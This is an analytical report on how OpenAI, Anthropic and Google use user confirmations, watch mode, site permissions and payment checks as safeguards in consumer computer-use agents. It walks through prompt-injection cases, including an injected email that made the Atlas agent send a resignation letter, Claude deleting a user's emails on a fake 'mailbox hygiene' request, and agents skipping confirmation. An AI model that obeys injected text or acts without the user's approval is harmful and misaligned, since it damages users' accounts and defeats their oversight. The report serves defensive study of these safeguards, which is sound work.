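# User confirmation as a safeguard in consumer computer-use agents

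## What the user of a computer-use agent is asked to do

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates a browser or computer roughly as a person would, by reading the screen or page, clicking and typing. The user describes a task in ordinary words, such as booking a table or comparing phone contracts, and the agent uses websites to carry it out. OpenAI (the company behind ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) sell such agents to the public.

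A computer-use agent's mistake can delete a file or leak a secret, whereas a chatbot's mistake usually only produces a wrong sentence. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, stresses this difference at the start. All three companies therefore have the agent stop at certain moments and require the customer to look, decide or carry out a step. Most of these customers are lay users, meaning they have no training in security or in supervising automated systems. How much protection they add depends on what they can see and do when the agent stops.

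### How the agent works

Suppose a runner wants to replace her worn-out shoes. She is logged in to an online shop, which has her address and card on file, and to her email account, which holds the receipt for the old pair. She tells the agent to look up the receipt and buy the same model in the same size for no more than €120.

When a runner asks a computer-use agent to reorder her shoes, a program takes a screenshot of the browser and sends it to the AI model with her request. The model works out the next step and returns an instruction, such as to click at a certain point or type certain words. The program carries out the instruction and sends back a new screenshot. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) calls the parts of this loop perception, reasoning and action. The loop repeats until the model judges the task complete or needs something from the user. To order the shoes, the agent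 might search the inbox for the shop's name, open the receipt, find the shoe model and size, switch to the shop's site, pick a listing, choose the size, fill the cart and go to checkout, all without the runner specifying any of the clicks.

The model proposes an action and a separate program executes it in the browser, so the user can be asked a question in between. Before the developer's program runs an action, a safety system in the version Google offers to developers can label it as allowed, needing the user's approval, or blocked. OpenAI trained its 2025 model itself to stop and ask the user.

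The chance for a user to check an action is easy to miss, because models often return several actions at once, such as clicking, typing and then looking at the screen again. Anthropic's developer guide, *Computer use tool*, points out that such a batch can complete a multistep action in one turn, so any human check has to come before each action. Otherwise, a batch that selects a shoe size, adds the shoes to the cart and presses the buy button would finish before anyone saw the size.

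### What can go wrong

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety report on an early agent called Operator, sorts the dangers by whether they come from the user, the model or the website. Google's *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model* gives almost the same list: deliberate misuse, unexpected behaviour by the model, and prompt injections and scams on the web.

A user may ask for something harmful. The runner's request is innocent, but another user could tell the same agent to buy illegal goods or to order shoes with a stolen login.

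The model may make a mistake, such as misreading a size 39 as a 38 or ordering two pairs. OpenAI also uses a shoe purchase as an example, and treats buying the wrong pair as a nuisance that still warrants a safeguard. It grades risky actions by how bad the result could be and how easily someone can undo it. The runner can probably return the shoes, but she can't unsend an email. Google's help page for its consumer agent, *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, warns that the agent may add the wrong quantity to a cart, buy something without permission or report a job as done when it isn't.

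A website may mislead the model. The best-known method is prompt injection, in which someone places text in a page, email or file and the agent wrongly treats it as an instruction. This can work because the model receives both the user's request and the page contents as input, and has to work out which words carry the user's authority. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives a mild example, in which text in an apartment listing leads an AI to recommend that apartment whatever the user's criteria. A shoe seller could do the same by writing in a product description that AI shoppers should choose that pair. The only harm would be that the runner ended up with shoes that suit her less well.

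Google warns its users that the agent may be able to read the sentence even if the user can't see it. Because the agent is also signed in to her email, a more malicious sentence could make it search her inbox. OpenAI classifies prompt injection as a model mistake because it causes harm only if the model follows the injected text. It also counts the same user checks as safeguards against prompt injection and other model mistakes.

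### Where the user comes in

The companies bring the user in at several points, under various names. The runner would not necessarily meet all of them in one product.

Before the agent starts, it may show her a plan. In plan approval, she approves the whole plan once, and the agent then works through it without asking at each step. In Google's Chrome agent, she reads the plan and clicks a button to start the task. In the older side panel of Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, the plan lists the websites the agent will use and its approach, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*. Both agents still stop later for some sensitive steps. A plan for the shoes would show whether the agent had understood "the same model", but not which listing it would pick, because it would not have looked at any yet.

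Site permission is a standing decision to let the agent read or act on a given website. Claude in Chrome also lets users permit a single action. The runner would presumably allow the shop and her email without much thought, but a request to visit a third site ought to get her attention. *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's help page for one of its current agents, tells users that they still need to review important actions on sites they have allowed.

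OpenAI's earlier products required the user to stay while the agent was in her inbox. A setting called watch mode paused the agent on sensitive sites when she stopped watching. OpenAI compared watching an agent on such a site to keeping one's hands on the wheel of a self-driving car. The software could detect that she had left the page or become inactive, but not whether she was paying attention. Watch mode was a feature of ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI has since withdrawn, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*. Tasks in the newer cloud browser can continue after the user closes her computer, until the agent needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation.

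In a takeover, the user performs a step herself and then returns control to the agent. Takeovers are usually for entering passwords or payment details, and OpenAI promised in *Introducing Operator* (2025) not to collect or screenshot what the user enters during one. The runner is already logged in, so a takeover would most likely come at the end of the task. Google's agent may ask her to finalise the payment. Anthropic bars Claude in Chrome from making purchases, so she would have to place the order herself.

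If the product does let the agent press the button, the last check is a confirmation, in which the agent asks the user to approve a named action before taking it. Confirmations are for consequential actions, meaning those that change something outside the agent, such as paying, sending, deleting or sharing. OpenAI's *Computer use*, another guide for developers, advises letting the agent do all the safe work first and having it ask immediately before the risky step, with an explanation of the action and the risk. For the shoes, that means asking when the only step left is to place the order. The agent should ask earlier when sensitive data is involved. OpenAI counts typing a phone number into a web form as sharing it, so the agent should ask before it types the number, unless the user has already approved that specific use. Only the user can give approval, so the agent should not accept a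 claim on the page that the customer has already agreed.

### Which dangers these checks can reach

User confirmation does little to stop harmful requests, because the person who makes the request is also the one asked to confirm it. Someone who wants to order with a stolen login will approve the order. A confirmation might make someone reconsider if they had not realised that their request would hurt a third party, but that is a narrow case. OpenAI relies on the model's refusals, blocked websites and monitoring for abuse to prevent harmful tasks, and lists no user check against them.

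With mistakes and misleading websites the user has a reason to want the safeguard to work.

| Form of control | Against a mistake by the model | Against a misleading website |
|---|---|---|
| Plan approval | Can reveal a misread request before work starts, but not a later misclick | Comes before the agent has read the page; helps if the agent then keeps to the plan |
| Site permission | Limits where a mistake can happen | Can keep the agent off an unfamiliar site, but does nothing about text on a site she has allowed |
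| Watch mode | Gives her a chance to see a wrong click and step in | Gives her a chance to see odd behaviour, though hidden text stays hidden |
| Takeover | Puts her in front of the real checkout page | Can keep passwords and card details away from the model; a fake page may still fool her |
| Confirmation | Can stop the wrong order before the shop receives it | Can stop an order or an outgoing email, if the agent asks and the request reveals the problem |

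Misleading websites are almost always harder for the user to catch than the agent's accidental mistakes, because an attacker chooses what the agent reads and can aim for a result that looks ordinary when the user is asked to confirm it. With the doctored shoe listing, the confirmation would show the runner a plausible pair within her budget, and she would have to compare it with the old receipt to notice the problem. OpenAI describes confirmations and watch mode as "speed bumps" for attackers, which seems about right.

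### What a confirmation needs in order to work

Suppose the user's old shoes were a size 39 and the agent has put a 38 in the cart. Five things must all be true for a confirmation to keep the wrong shoes from arriving.

1. The agent asks. The model, or the software around it, has to recognise that the next click is a consequential action. In a shop with one-click ordering, the button that buys may look much like the button that fills the cart.
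2. The request shows what matters. "Shall I place the order?" leaves out the size. In the launch version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the company told users to check the website and recipient, the details of the item, the price and the proposed action. They can do that only if those things are in front of them.
3. The user notices the fault. The runner has a handicap here, because she delegated the reading of the receipt and may not have the right size in her head.
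4. The user refuses. She may see the 38, suppose that the agent had a reason for it, and approve anyway.
5. The action taken is the one approved. A page can reload or a price can change between the question and the click. Chen and colleagues note that even a short delay can cause a failure of this sort, which security engineers call time-of-check to time-of-use.

Research on human oversight in general describes similar conditions. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that a person overseeing an AI system is effective only if they have causal power over the system or its effects, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control and fitting intentions. Self-control includes being able to keep one's attention on the task. The fifth condition above concerns causal power, since a "no" that changes nothing is what they call a pseudo-option.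 The customer with the stolen login lacks fitting intentions. Their standard for knowledge is modest, so the runner needs to know the size, the price and the seller, but not how the page works.

Confirmation requires more than their four conditions, though. Someone standing beside a factory robot with a stop button can press it at any moment, but the runner, if she has gone off to do something else, can intervene only when the agent asks her to confirm.

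All five conditions must hold, so small failure rates compound. Let p₁ be the chance that the agent asks about a wrong action, p₂ the chance that the request then shows the fault, and so on, each given that the earlier conditions held. The chance that the confirmation stops the wrong action is p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅. If each were 0.9, a value invented for illustration, the product would be about 0.59, and roughly four wrong orders in ten would get past the confirmation. Another safeguard might still catch them, or the runner might return the shoes.

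Published measurements cover parts of this chain. Confirmation recall measures how often the agent asks when an action should trigger a confirmation, and it bears on p₁. Catch rate measures how often users stop the wrong actions they are shown, and it depends on both the request and the user. An agent could have very high recall while its users approved nearly everything, so later sections examine the conditions separately.

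## What OpenAI says the user will check

OpenAI released Operator in January 2025 and a series of successors since, and the user's role in keeping them safe has changed considerably. Operator required users to stay at the screen while it was in their inbox. A dot, the always-on agent that OpenAI introduced in September 2026, keeps working while the user does something else. The user controls it mainly by setting rules beforehand and giving approval when it asks.

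### How OpenAI sorted the risks

OpenAI wrote the basic policy for Operator and carried it over to the agents that followed in 2025. The Operator System Card separates a task, which is the user's goal, from the actions the model takes to reach it. If the task is to buy shoes, the actions are searching the shop, going to the checkout page and completing the purchase. OpenAI graded both tasks and actions by severity and reversibility.

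OpenAI graded tasks as well as actions, so the agent can turn down a dangerous task before it clicks on anything. If only one action is dangerous, the agent can do the rest of the work and stop at that action. The grading led to three treatments.

| Treatment | OpenAI's examples | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Buying or selling stocks, bank transactions, high-stakes decisions | Does the job without the agent |
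| Confirm | Completing a purchase, sending an email, deleting a calendar event | Approves or rejects the named action |
| Supervise | Work on sites such as email, where the agent might share private information by accident | Stays on the page while the agent works |

One task could require two of these safeguards. For the agent to send a message from her Gmail account, the user had to stay on the page and approve the message.

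The refusals show the limits of OpenAI's trust in the other two treatments. For the most expensive mistakes, it did not think that asking the user was enough. A user could have confirmed a bank transfer just as she confirmed a shoe order, with the amount and the recipient in front of her, but OpenAI had Operator decline the transfer. OpenAI called this a decision for an early stage. Six months later, though, its next agent, ChatGPT agent, was still supposed to refuse account transfers, gambling and purchases of regulated goods.

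Sorting actions by type can also miss how harmful an error could be. When OpenAI ran the model without safeguards on 100 typical requests, it counted five errors that were hard to undo or possibly severe. One was a medication reminder set for the wrong date. The risk of setting a reminder depends on what it is for, even though it looks like one of the more harmless things an agent can do. OpenAI's general rule, that the agent should ask before finalising anything that affects the state of the world, is broad enough to cover a reminder, but an agent that applied it so broadly would ask about nearly everything.

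### What an Operator user saw

OpenAI published two sample confirmations. In one, a user had told Operator to email a request for a password reset. The agent wrote the email and left it open on the screen, where the user could read all of it. It then said in the chat who the email was for and asked whether to send it.

In the other, a user wanted to delete all the emails under a Gmail label for GitHub notifications. The agent said it had selected them all and asked whether to delete them, but it didn't list them or say how many there were. To find out, the user had to look at the picture of the browser, which showed two selected emails.

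The user has good reason to look at the screen, because the model that may have made a mistake also writes the confirmation question. If it has ticked the wrong emails without detecting the error, its message in the chat will still describe the right ones, and the error will be visible only on the screen.

The same problem appears in an example of a prompt injection that OpenAI regards as defeated. A user tells Operator to check her email. The subject line of one message labels it as instructions for Operator that should be opened immediately, and the body directs the reader to take a survey. Operator stops and asks the user whether to follow the link, but it describes the message as an email from her, with a survey she had requested. OpenAI is right that the pause gives her a chance to refuse. A user who doesn't remember a survey would probably do so, but one in a hurry might assume that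 she had requested it and forgotten.

Separate software, the prompt injection monitor, examined the screen during the task and paused Operator when it detected a likely attack. This pause also left the decision to the user, who saw a warning about a potential risk and could either resume the task or keep it paused. An attack that OpenAI's software had detected could therefore still succeed if the user chose to continue.

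OpenAI presents user confirmations as a much stronger safeguard against the model's own mistakes than against attackers. It says they cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%, which makes them the main safeguard against that risk. For prompt injection, it describes them, along with watch mode and refusals, as only slowing attacks rather than stopping them. In an addendum on the next version of Operator, OpenAI (2025) calls them base layers of defence and names the monitor as the primary one.

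Part of the reason for this difference is that an attacker can make the result look ordinary. Another is that OpenAI trained the model itself to stop and ask the user. A model that has misread a shoe size can still recognise that it is about to buy something, so it still asks, but one misled by an attacker's instructions may also have been misled into treating the purchase as a step that needs no confirmation.

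### Watching the agent work

Confirmations help only if the agent asks for them, and in OpenAI's test the first version of Operator failed to ask in about 8% of the cases where it should have. Watch mode required the user to supervise everything on certain sites, whether or not the agent recognised a risky step.

When a user left her inbox, Operator stopped and showed a notice that named the site, warned that the site handled sensitive data and suggested enlarging the browser view. She could press "Keep paused" or "Monitor task". OpenAI said the rule was meant to prevent accidental sharing of sensitive information. Asking for approval just before an email is sent would not prevent every mistake in an inbox, such as the bulk removal of labels, which happened twice in OpenAI's trial.

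In May 2025 OpenAI replaced the model behind Operator with one based on o3, a model trained to reason before answering. The user's role stayed the same. OpenAI listed confirmations and watch mode as safeguards against both mistakes and prompt injection, and said that confirmations remove most of the risk of the agent giving away private data by accident. For this to work, the agent has to recognise when it is about to share private data. That is harder than recognising a purchase, because a buy button is fairly easy to spot, while an agent can give away a phone number by typing it into an ordinary form.

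ChatGPT agent followed in July 2025, combining Operator's browser with a research tool, a terminal for running code, and links to outside accounts such as Google Drive. OpenAI acknowledged that prompt injection could do more damage than before because the agent could use more tools at once. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), watch mode came on when the agent's browser entered a sensitive context, such as a signed-in email or bank account, and stayed on for the rest of the task.

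One risk OpenAI names for this product is that the agent makes a mistake "or fails to get user confirmation when it should". It lists two safeguards against that risk, confirmations and watch mode. A confirmation can't help when the agent fails to ask for one, so watch mode was the only listed safeguard for that case. OpenAI said at the time that it might revisit watch mode as its other safeguards developed.

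OpenAI also listed watch mode as a safeguard against users who ask for something harmful, which it had not done for either version of Operator. Watch mode seems to add little there, because such a user has no wish to stop the agent. It might slow down someone who wanted to run many harmful tasks at once, since each would need somebody at the screen.

The AI Agent Index, a public catalogue of agents hosted at MIT, reports that ChatGPT agent could ask the user for feedback and, in some cases, proceed automatically if none came. It therefore rates the agent's autonomy as L2 to L4. At L2, the user and agent pass control back and forth, at L3 the agent consults the user, and at L4 it can proceed without the user's reply.

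The same entry says that some steps, such as checking out the items in a cart, needed the user's input, so ChatGPT agent would not necessarily buy things when its user failed to respond. Most likely, the agent treated a question about preferences differently from a request for approval. If it had asked the runner whether she wanted the blue or the black pair while she was away from her desk, it might have picked one and continued to the checkout. She would then have had to notice the colour when asked to approve the purchase, even though the agent had already recognised that it should ask her which colour she wanted.

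### Atlas, and a test of watch mode

In October 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent. The agent clicks and types in the user's own browser, where they may already be signed in to their accounts, whereas Operator worked in a separate browser.

Shortly after the launch, Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, described the user's controls in a post on Twitter. Users could run the agent in a logged-out mode, which gave it no access to their credentials, and Stuckey recommended this for any task that didn't need their accounts. He thought logged-in mode was best suited to narrow requests on very trusted sites. He considered adding ingredients to a shopping cart safer than telling the agent to go through one's email and do whatever was needed.

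The runner's request falls in between. It is narrow, but it sends the agent into both her inbox and a shop. She could make it safer by opening the receipt herself and telling a logged-out agent which shoe and size to look for. But she would then be doing the part she most wanted to hand over, and she would still have to sign in to place the order.

Stuckey said that Atlas had a watch mode for sensitive sites, which alerted the user to the nature of the site and required her to keep its tab active. The agent would pause if she moved away, so that she stayed "aware—and in control". In *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), Simon Willison, a software developer who has written about prompt injection for years, described testing the feature on GitHub and an online banking site. Neither seemed to trigger watch mode, and the agent kept navigating after he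 switched to another application.

This was one person's quick test on two sites. Willison switched applications, which may leave the browser tab active, so the software might not have detected that he had left. He also doesn't say whether he was signed in at the bank, which could matter because OpenAI's July description of watch mode used a signed-in account as its example. Neither detail fully explains the result, because Stuckey had promised an alert about the sensitive site as well as a pause, and Willison saw no sign that watch mode had turned on.

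The test is a better guide to what a customer can expect. Willison had just read Stuckey's description of watch mode when he tried it on a bank's site, which most people would call sensitive, and he got no protection that he could see. A lay user who had read the same post might have left the computer, trusting the agent to stop. A safeguard that depends on the user's presence has to make clear when the user needs to be there. Willison thought watch mode sounded reasonable in theory, but he wanted to see it working before he counted it as meaningful protection.

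His broader complaint about the logged-in mode was that OpenAI was delegating security decisions to customers by asking them to judge which sites were trustworthy and which requests were narrow enough. He called this "an unfair burden to place on almost any user". Stuckey conceded that prompt injection was still an unsolved problem and that attackers would put serious time and money into exploiting it.

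Two months later, OpenAI gave Atlas users fuller instructions. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) again recommends the logged-out mode and narrow requests. It also asks users to review confirmation requests carefully, checking that the action is correct and that any information the agent is about to share suits the context. The post doesn't mention watch mode. OpenAI may still have offered it, but a customer who followed the post's advice would have relied on confirmations.

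The same post describes a case where relying on them looks unwise. OpenAI had trained a model to attack the Atlas agent, rewarding it for finding emails or pages that took over the agent. One of its attacks began with a malicious email in the user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, treated its text as an instruction, and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead of writing the reply.

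OpenAI says the agent is designed to ask for confirmation before sending an email, but its account of the attack doesn't mention a confirmation. Almost any user would have refused to send this email, since it takes no expertise to notice that you are about to resign, so the outcome depended on whether the agent asked. OpenAI used attacks of this kind to train a new version of the agent and had already moved all Atlas users to it when it published the post.

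### A question that doesn't depend on the agent

By the spring of 2026, OpenAI had a confirmation that is triggered outside the model. OpenAI developed it in response to attacks that look more like ordinary office correspondence than commands. Outside researchers had reported one such attack on ChatGPT in 2025. It was an email about restructuring materials, written as a friendly follow-up to a meeting, that asked the reader to look up an employee's name and address. It also said the reader's AI assistant had full authorisation to retrieve the details and submit them to a "compliance validation system". In tests where a user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails about a new employee process, the attack worked half the time.

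OpenAI says that most attempts to extract private information fail because the model refuses. For the rest, it built a mechanism called Safe Url, which it describes in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026). Opening a link can leak information because the URL can contain data. If an agent opens a URL that ends with somebody's home address, whoever runs the site receives that address. Safe Url is designed to detect when information from the conversation is about to be sent this way. The system then either blocks the step and tells the agent to find another route, or shows the user the information and asks them to confirm. In Atlas, the check applies when the agent opens pages or uses bookmarks.

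This removes two of the weaknesses in Operator's confirmations. The confirmation prompt no longer depends on a model that an attacker may have fooled, and the user sees the actual data instead of the model's description of it. She still has to judge whether the site should have the data. With the restructuring email, she would see a colleague's name and address and would need to know that the site receiving them is not her employer's compliance validation system, which an employee of a large company might not know.

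OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Customers will sometimes deceive the worker, so the employer limits how much any one customer can get back. Similarly, OpenAI doesn't want an agent to take potentially dangerous actions or transfer sensitive information silently or without appropriate safeguards. Asking the user first is one way to meet that aim, though the refund limit in the comparison works without asking anyone.

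### Leaving the agent alone

Watch mode relied on the user being present until the agent finished. According to *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026), ChatGPT Work, an agent for long jobs across apps and files, can spend hours on an assignment after the user hands it over. OpenAI's cloud browser can also keep working while the user is away.

For the user, this is close to the opposite of watch mode, which would have stopped Operator when she left the inbox. Now the agent can continue, and its next question may reach her in the middle of something else, long after she set the task. This frees her time, which is presumably why she wanted an agent, but she loses the chance to see a wrong step that the agent doesn't ask about. OpenAI had earlier listed watch mode as a safeguard against such steps.

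Dots go further, since they can begin work that nobody has asked for. Each has its own computer and browser in the cloud and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. Its owner can talk to it in ChatGPT, Slack or Microsoft Teams. In one of OpenAI's demonstrations, a dot detects that its owner is working through dinner, checks the calendar and suggests two meals for delivery, with prices. After the owner picks one, the dot shows the order details and waits for approval before placing the order.

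The owner therefore makes two decisions about the dinner. The first makes the second easier because she has already seen the alternatives and the prices and can compare the order with them. The runner had nothing to compare her order with when her agent reached the checkout with a size she had never looked up.

OpenAI's *Introducing dots* promises customers that they are always in control, through permissions, action review and approvals. By default, a dot that does background research on its own initiative has only read-only tools, so it can look things up but not change them. Dots also leave sensitive jobs, such as changing a password, to the owner. The dinner order demonstration suggests that a dot waits before spending money, but doesn't establish that it always does. OpenAI has also shown dots turning interview transcripts into social media posts and updating presentations when plans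 change. A buyer would want to know whether the dot asks before it publishes the post or overwrites the slides.

Owners can settle some of this with Custom Rules, which can require their approval for particular actions or block those actions. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) tells owners to give their dots goals and define what the dots may do on their own. It also mentions a separate check before a dot acts that does not rely on the owner.

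Custom Rules let the user do part of her work in advance. She can think about a rule without an order waiting, and one good rule can cover hundreds of later actions. A rule that no email leaves without her approval would have caught the resignation letter, provided that software outside the model enforced it. However, she has to foresee what might go wrong. The runner would probably think of a rule about spending money, but she might not think of one about typing her phone number into a form. A lay user who has never seen an agent fail has little experience to draw on. Customers who never open the settings rely entirely on the defaults.

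A dot's owner can still follow what it is doing and redirect it through a feature called Activity View, according to Keverenge. Watching is optional, whereas Operator would continue working in an inbox only while the user watched. Watching all day would defeat most of the purpose of an always-on agent.

Few consumers can get a dot so far. At launch, OpenAI offered them to ChatGPT Pro subscribers outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and to some business customers. The runner, who pays in euros, would probably have to wait. Of the earlier products, ChatGPT agent and its watch mode are no longer available. OpenAI was still describing Atlas as a live product in March 2026.

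### Paying with ChatGPT Wallet

ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI announced on 13 November 2026, lets dots pay for things. OpenAI built it with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, and calls it the first wallet that lets agents pay without seeing the customer's card details and that requires a security check for every purchase (*Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026).

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, explains that the user adds a card once. Before each purchase, she reviews the items, the total and the card, and approves them with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint scan. Her approval creates a record of what she allowed the agent to buy. The payment network then issues a payment token, a stand-in for the card with its own number, security code and expiry date. The agent and the shop handle the token and never see the real card.

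The order of these steps matters more than the fingerprint, because the network issues a payment token only after the owner approves. A dot that tried to pay through Wallet without requesting approval would have no token. An attacker who had completely fooled the dot would still need the owner to look at the order and put her finger on the sensor. Operator, by contrast, requested confirmation before a purchase because OpenAI had trained it to, and training can fail.

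If a malicious page tricks the agent into revealing the payment details, the token protects the customer's real card because the thief gets a substitute number. The customer doesn't have to notice the attack for this to work. In a takeover on Operator, the user kept her card details from the agent by typing them in herself, but a convincing fake checkout page could still have collected them.

Wallet can control only the payments that go through it. The runner's shop already has her card on file, and an order charged to that card would presumably need no token. She would again depend on the agent to recognise the buy button and ask her to confirm.

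A fingerprint shows that the right person was holding the phone when someone approved the order, but not that she read it. She has a chance to catch the 38 only if the item's description includes the size, not just the brand and model. The record of her approval will look the same whether or not the description included the size, and in a dispute it could count for or against her. Customers keep their card's usual protections for eligible disputes. Constantin gives a defective item as an example, but shoes that an agent ordered in the wrong size are not defective.

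Some companies won't accept an agent's purchase even if the user has approved it. Amazon stops agents from buying on its platform, and United Airlines has announced that it will block them from booking tickets. Other companies' fraud-detection software may mistake a legitimate agent's order for fraud and cancel it. OpenAI is working with fraud-detection firms to reduce these errors. For now, it has limited Wallet to adult ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the US with eligible American cards.

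The check on every purchase may not last. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, notes that OpenAI ultimately wants agents to have more control. The company expects customers to eventually hand purchases over entirely, and to set limits on spending, on categories of goods or on the period in which the agent may buy. Such limits work well against large losses, and software can enforce them without anyone's attention, but they are much weaker against small mistakes. If the runner allowed her agent up to €120 for footwear this month, it could not buy her a €400 pair, but it could buy the shoes in size 38 without asking her.

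## What Anthropic and Google say the user will check

ChatGPT Wallet lets an agent pay after the user approves the order. Anthropic and Google are more inclined to have users make the payment themselves. For emails, forms, files and websites, both companies rely on the user's permission much as OpenAI does, though both have since 2025 changed what they ask users to permit.

### Claude for Chrome

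Anthropic released its first computer-use tool, which was meant for developers, in October 2024. Claude could see the screen but had no browser interface of its own. In August 2025 Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* introduced an extension that lets Claude work in the customer's Chrome browser. The first users were 1,000 subscribers to the company's Max plan. Anthropic wanted testers without safety-critical or otherwise sensitive setups, and it advised them to keep Claude away from financial, legal and medical sites.

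Anthropic called permissions the first line of defence against prompt injection. It meant site permissions, which users could withdraw in the settings at any time, and confirmations before high-risk steps such as publishing, purchasing and sharing personal data. Users could opt into an experimental autonomous mode, in which Claude worked without the usual approvals but kept some safeguards for highly sensitive actions.

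Anthropic's main example of a successful attack shows a limit of site permissions. A user asked Claude to process her inbox, which contained an email posing as a message from her employer. The email asked for messages to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene" and said that no further confirmation was necessary. Claude deleted the user's emails without asking her and described this as a request from the security team. Site permissions didn't help because Claude needed access to the inbox for its task. Only a confirmation request could have given the user a chance to stop the deletion beforehand.

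Asking the user to confirm might not have prevented the deletion. Claude had accepted the email as genuine, so it would probably have repeated the attacker's reason when asking, as Operator did when it asked about the survey. An employee might well agree to a deletion that her security team appeared to have requested. Anthropic reports that with its newer defences, Claude recognises the email as phishing and does not act on it, so the user does not have to decide.

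### How manual approval works

Anthropic has renamed the extension's hands-on setting from "Ask before acting" to "Manually approve". According to Anthropic's permissions guide, what the user sees depends on her version of the side panel.

In the older panel, the user either approves a plan and its list of websites or clicks "Make changes" to reject the plan and explain what she wants. After approval, Claude must ask before using a website outside the list, departing from the plan, downloading a file or entering sensitive information.

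The runner's list would contain her email provider and the shop. If text hidden in an email then directed Claude to a site she had never heard of, she would be asked to allow access to it. She could find that odd without knowing what prompt injection is. Approving sites is therefore one of the better things to ask of a lay user, although it would not have helped against the mailbox hygiene email.

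The newer panel runs as a session of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, and doesn't give the user a plan to approve. Claude may ask a question or two about the task, then requests approval before each action. The user can allow the action once, allow everything on that website, or deny it. Finding a receipt and filling a cart takes many small steps, so the runner could face a dozen requests before one that matters. Clicking "Allow all for this website" would end them. The most cautious setting therefore gives her a strong reason to grant that standing permission early.

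Even with that standing permission, Claude asks before it downloads a file, enters potentially sensitive information into a page or grants an authorisation. Anthropic also requires explicit permission, in every mode, for permanent deletions and changes to the permission settings. Sending a message is on neither list, although the 2025 announcement gave publishing as its first example of a high-risk action. Claude might treat some messages as sensitive information, but the guide doesn't define the term. The resignation letter that the Atlas agent sent to a chief executive, for example, contained nothing like a password or card number. A user who has given Claude free use of her email site can't tell from the guide whether it would ask before sending such a letter.

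Many customers will not approve actions one by one, because the newer panel defaults to "Automatically approve". In this mode, software reviews each action and Claude asks for approval only when necessary.

Anthropic tells users that in a third setting, "Skip all approvals", Claude doesn't pause to ask and nothing checks its actions automatically. Later in the same guide, Anthropic promises that Claude needs explicit permission for deletions and sensitive data in every mode. Taken literally, the two statements conflict. Perhaps the model is still trained to ask in those cases, but a customer couldn't test this without risking some emails.

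### What Anthropic moved between asking and forbidding

Anthropic has tightened one of its rules and loosened two others. During the pilot, Claude was supposed to ask before making a purchase, but Anthropic now prohibits purchases altogether. The pilot version also blocked all financial sites. Only adult content and pirated material remain on the list of blocked categories in Anthropic's current safety page, *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, and Claude asks permission before opening a financial site. Anthropic still strongly advises against using Claude to manage financial accounts.

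Anthropic's rule on permanent deletion has changed in the same way. An earlier version of its permissions guide prohibited Claude from emptying the trash or deleting emails, files and messages. The current version allows all of these if the user explicitly agrees, so the user makes the final decision about the action in Anthropic's example attack. A ban would protect her better against that email, but it would also stop her from using Claude to clear out an overfull inbox.

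For passwords, Anthropic relies less on the user's judgement. Claude can work with 1Password, a password manager that fills in the login directly. The password and any one-time code never reach the model, so a malicious page can't trick Claude into revealing them.

The list of prohibited actions includes "Completing instructions from emails or web content". Unlike the other entries, this is a rule that a fooled model can't apply. Claude can recognise a checkout page and stop, but when a prompt injection succeeds, Claude has mistaken the attacker's text for part of the user's request and sees nothing to refuse. The attack tests measure how often Claude behaves as Anthropic intends.

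### What the attack tests measured

Anthropic published results with its 2025 pilot from 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without its new mitigations and 11.2% of the time with them. A separate set of four attack types used places where a person would be unlikely to look, such as hidden form fields in a page's code or the text in a tab title. The mitigations reduced the success rate on that set from 35.7% to 0%.

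Anthropic ran all of these tests in autonomous mode, a detail it mentions in an easily missed parenthesis. It compared two versions of Claude, and the drop to 11.2% came from changes to the software, such as better instructions to the model and blocked categories of sites. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported the drop and then listed permissions and action confirmations among the safety mitigations, which could lead a reader to think that watchful users had halved the rate.

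Claude may sometimes have stopped to ask for confirmation during the tests, since autonomous mode kept some safeguards for highly sensitive actions. If the testers counted those stops as failed attacks, the figures partly reflect whether Claude asks. Either way, the figures don't measure how a customer would have answered.

In November 2025 Anthropic published a test with a more persistent automated attacker, which tries and combines many techniques known to work and gets 100 attempts in each test environment. When Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's newest model, had no added safeguards, 8.0% of the attacks it encountered succeeded. The safeguards from the pilot lowered that rate only to 7.6%, while improved ones lowered it to 1.4%. For Opus 4.8, a later model, Anthropic's safety page lists a rate below 0.08% in an internal test that also combines known techniques.

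When the extension left its trial phase in August 2026, the original test had become too easy. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, no attack in it succeeded against three of the company's newer models, even without added safeguards. Anthropic replaced the test with stronger attacks from professional red-teamers, who are paid to break into systems to test them.

| Published | Attacks used | Model | No added safeguards | With safeguards |
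|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 123 cases in 29 scenarios | Not named | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Automated attacker, 100 attempts per environment | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| 2026 safety page | Known effective techniques, combined | Opus 4.8 | Not given | Below 0.08% |
| August 2026 | Stronger attacks from red-teamers | Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7% (2025 safeguards) |
| August 2026 | Stronger attacks from red-teamers | Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% |
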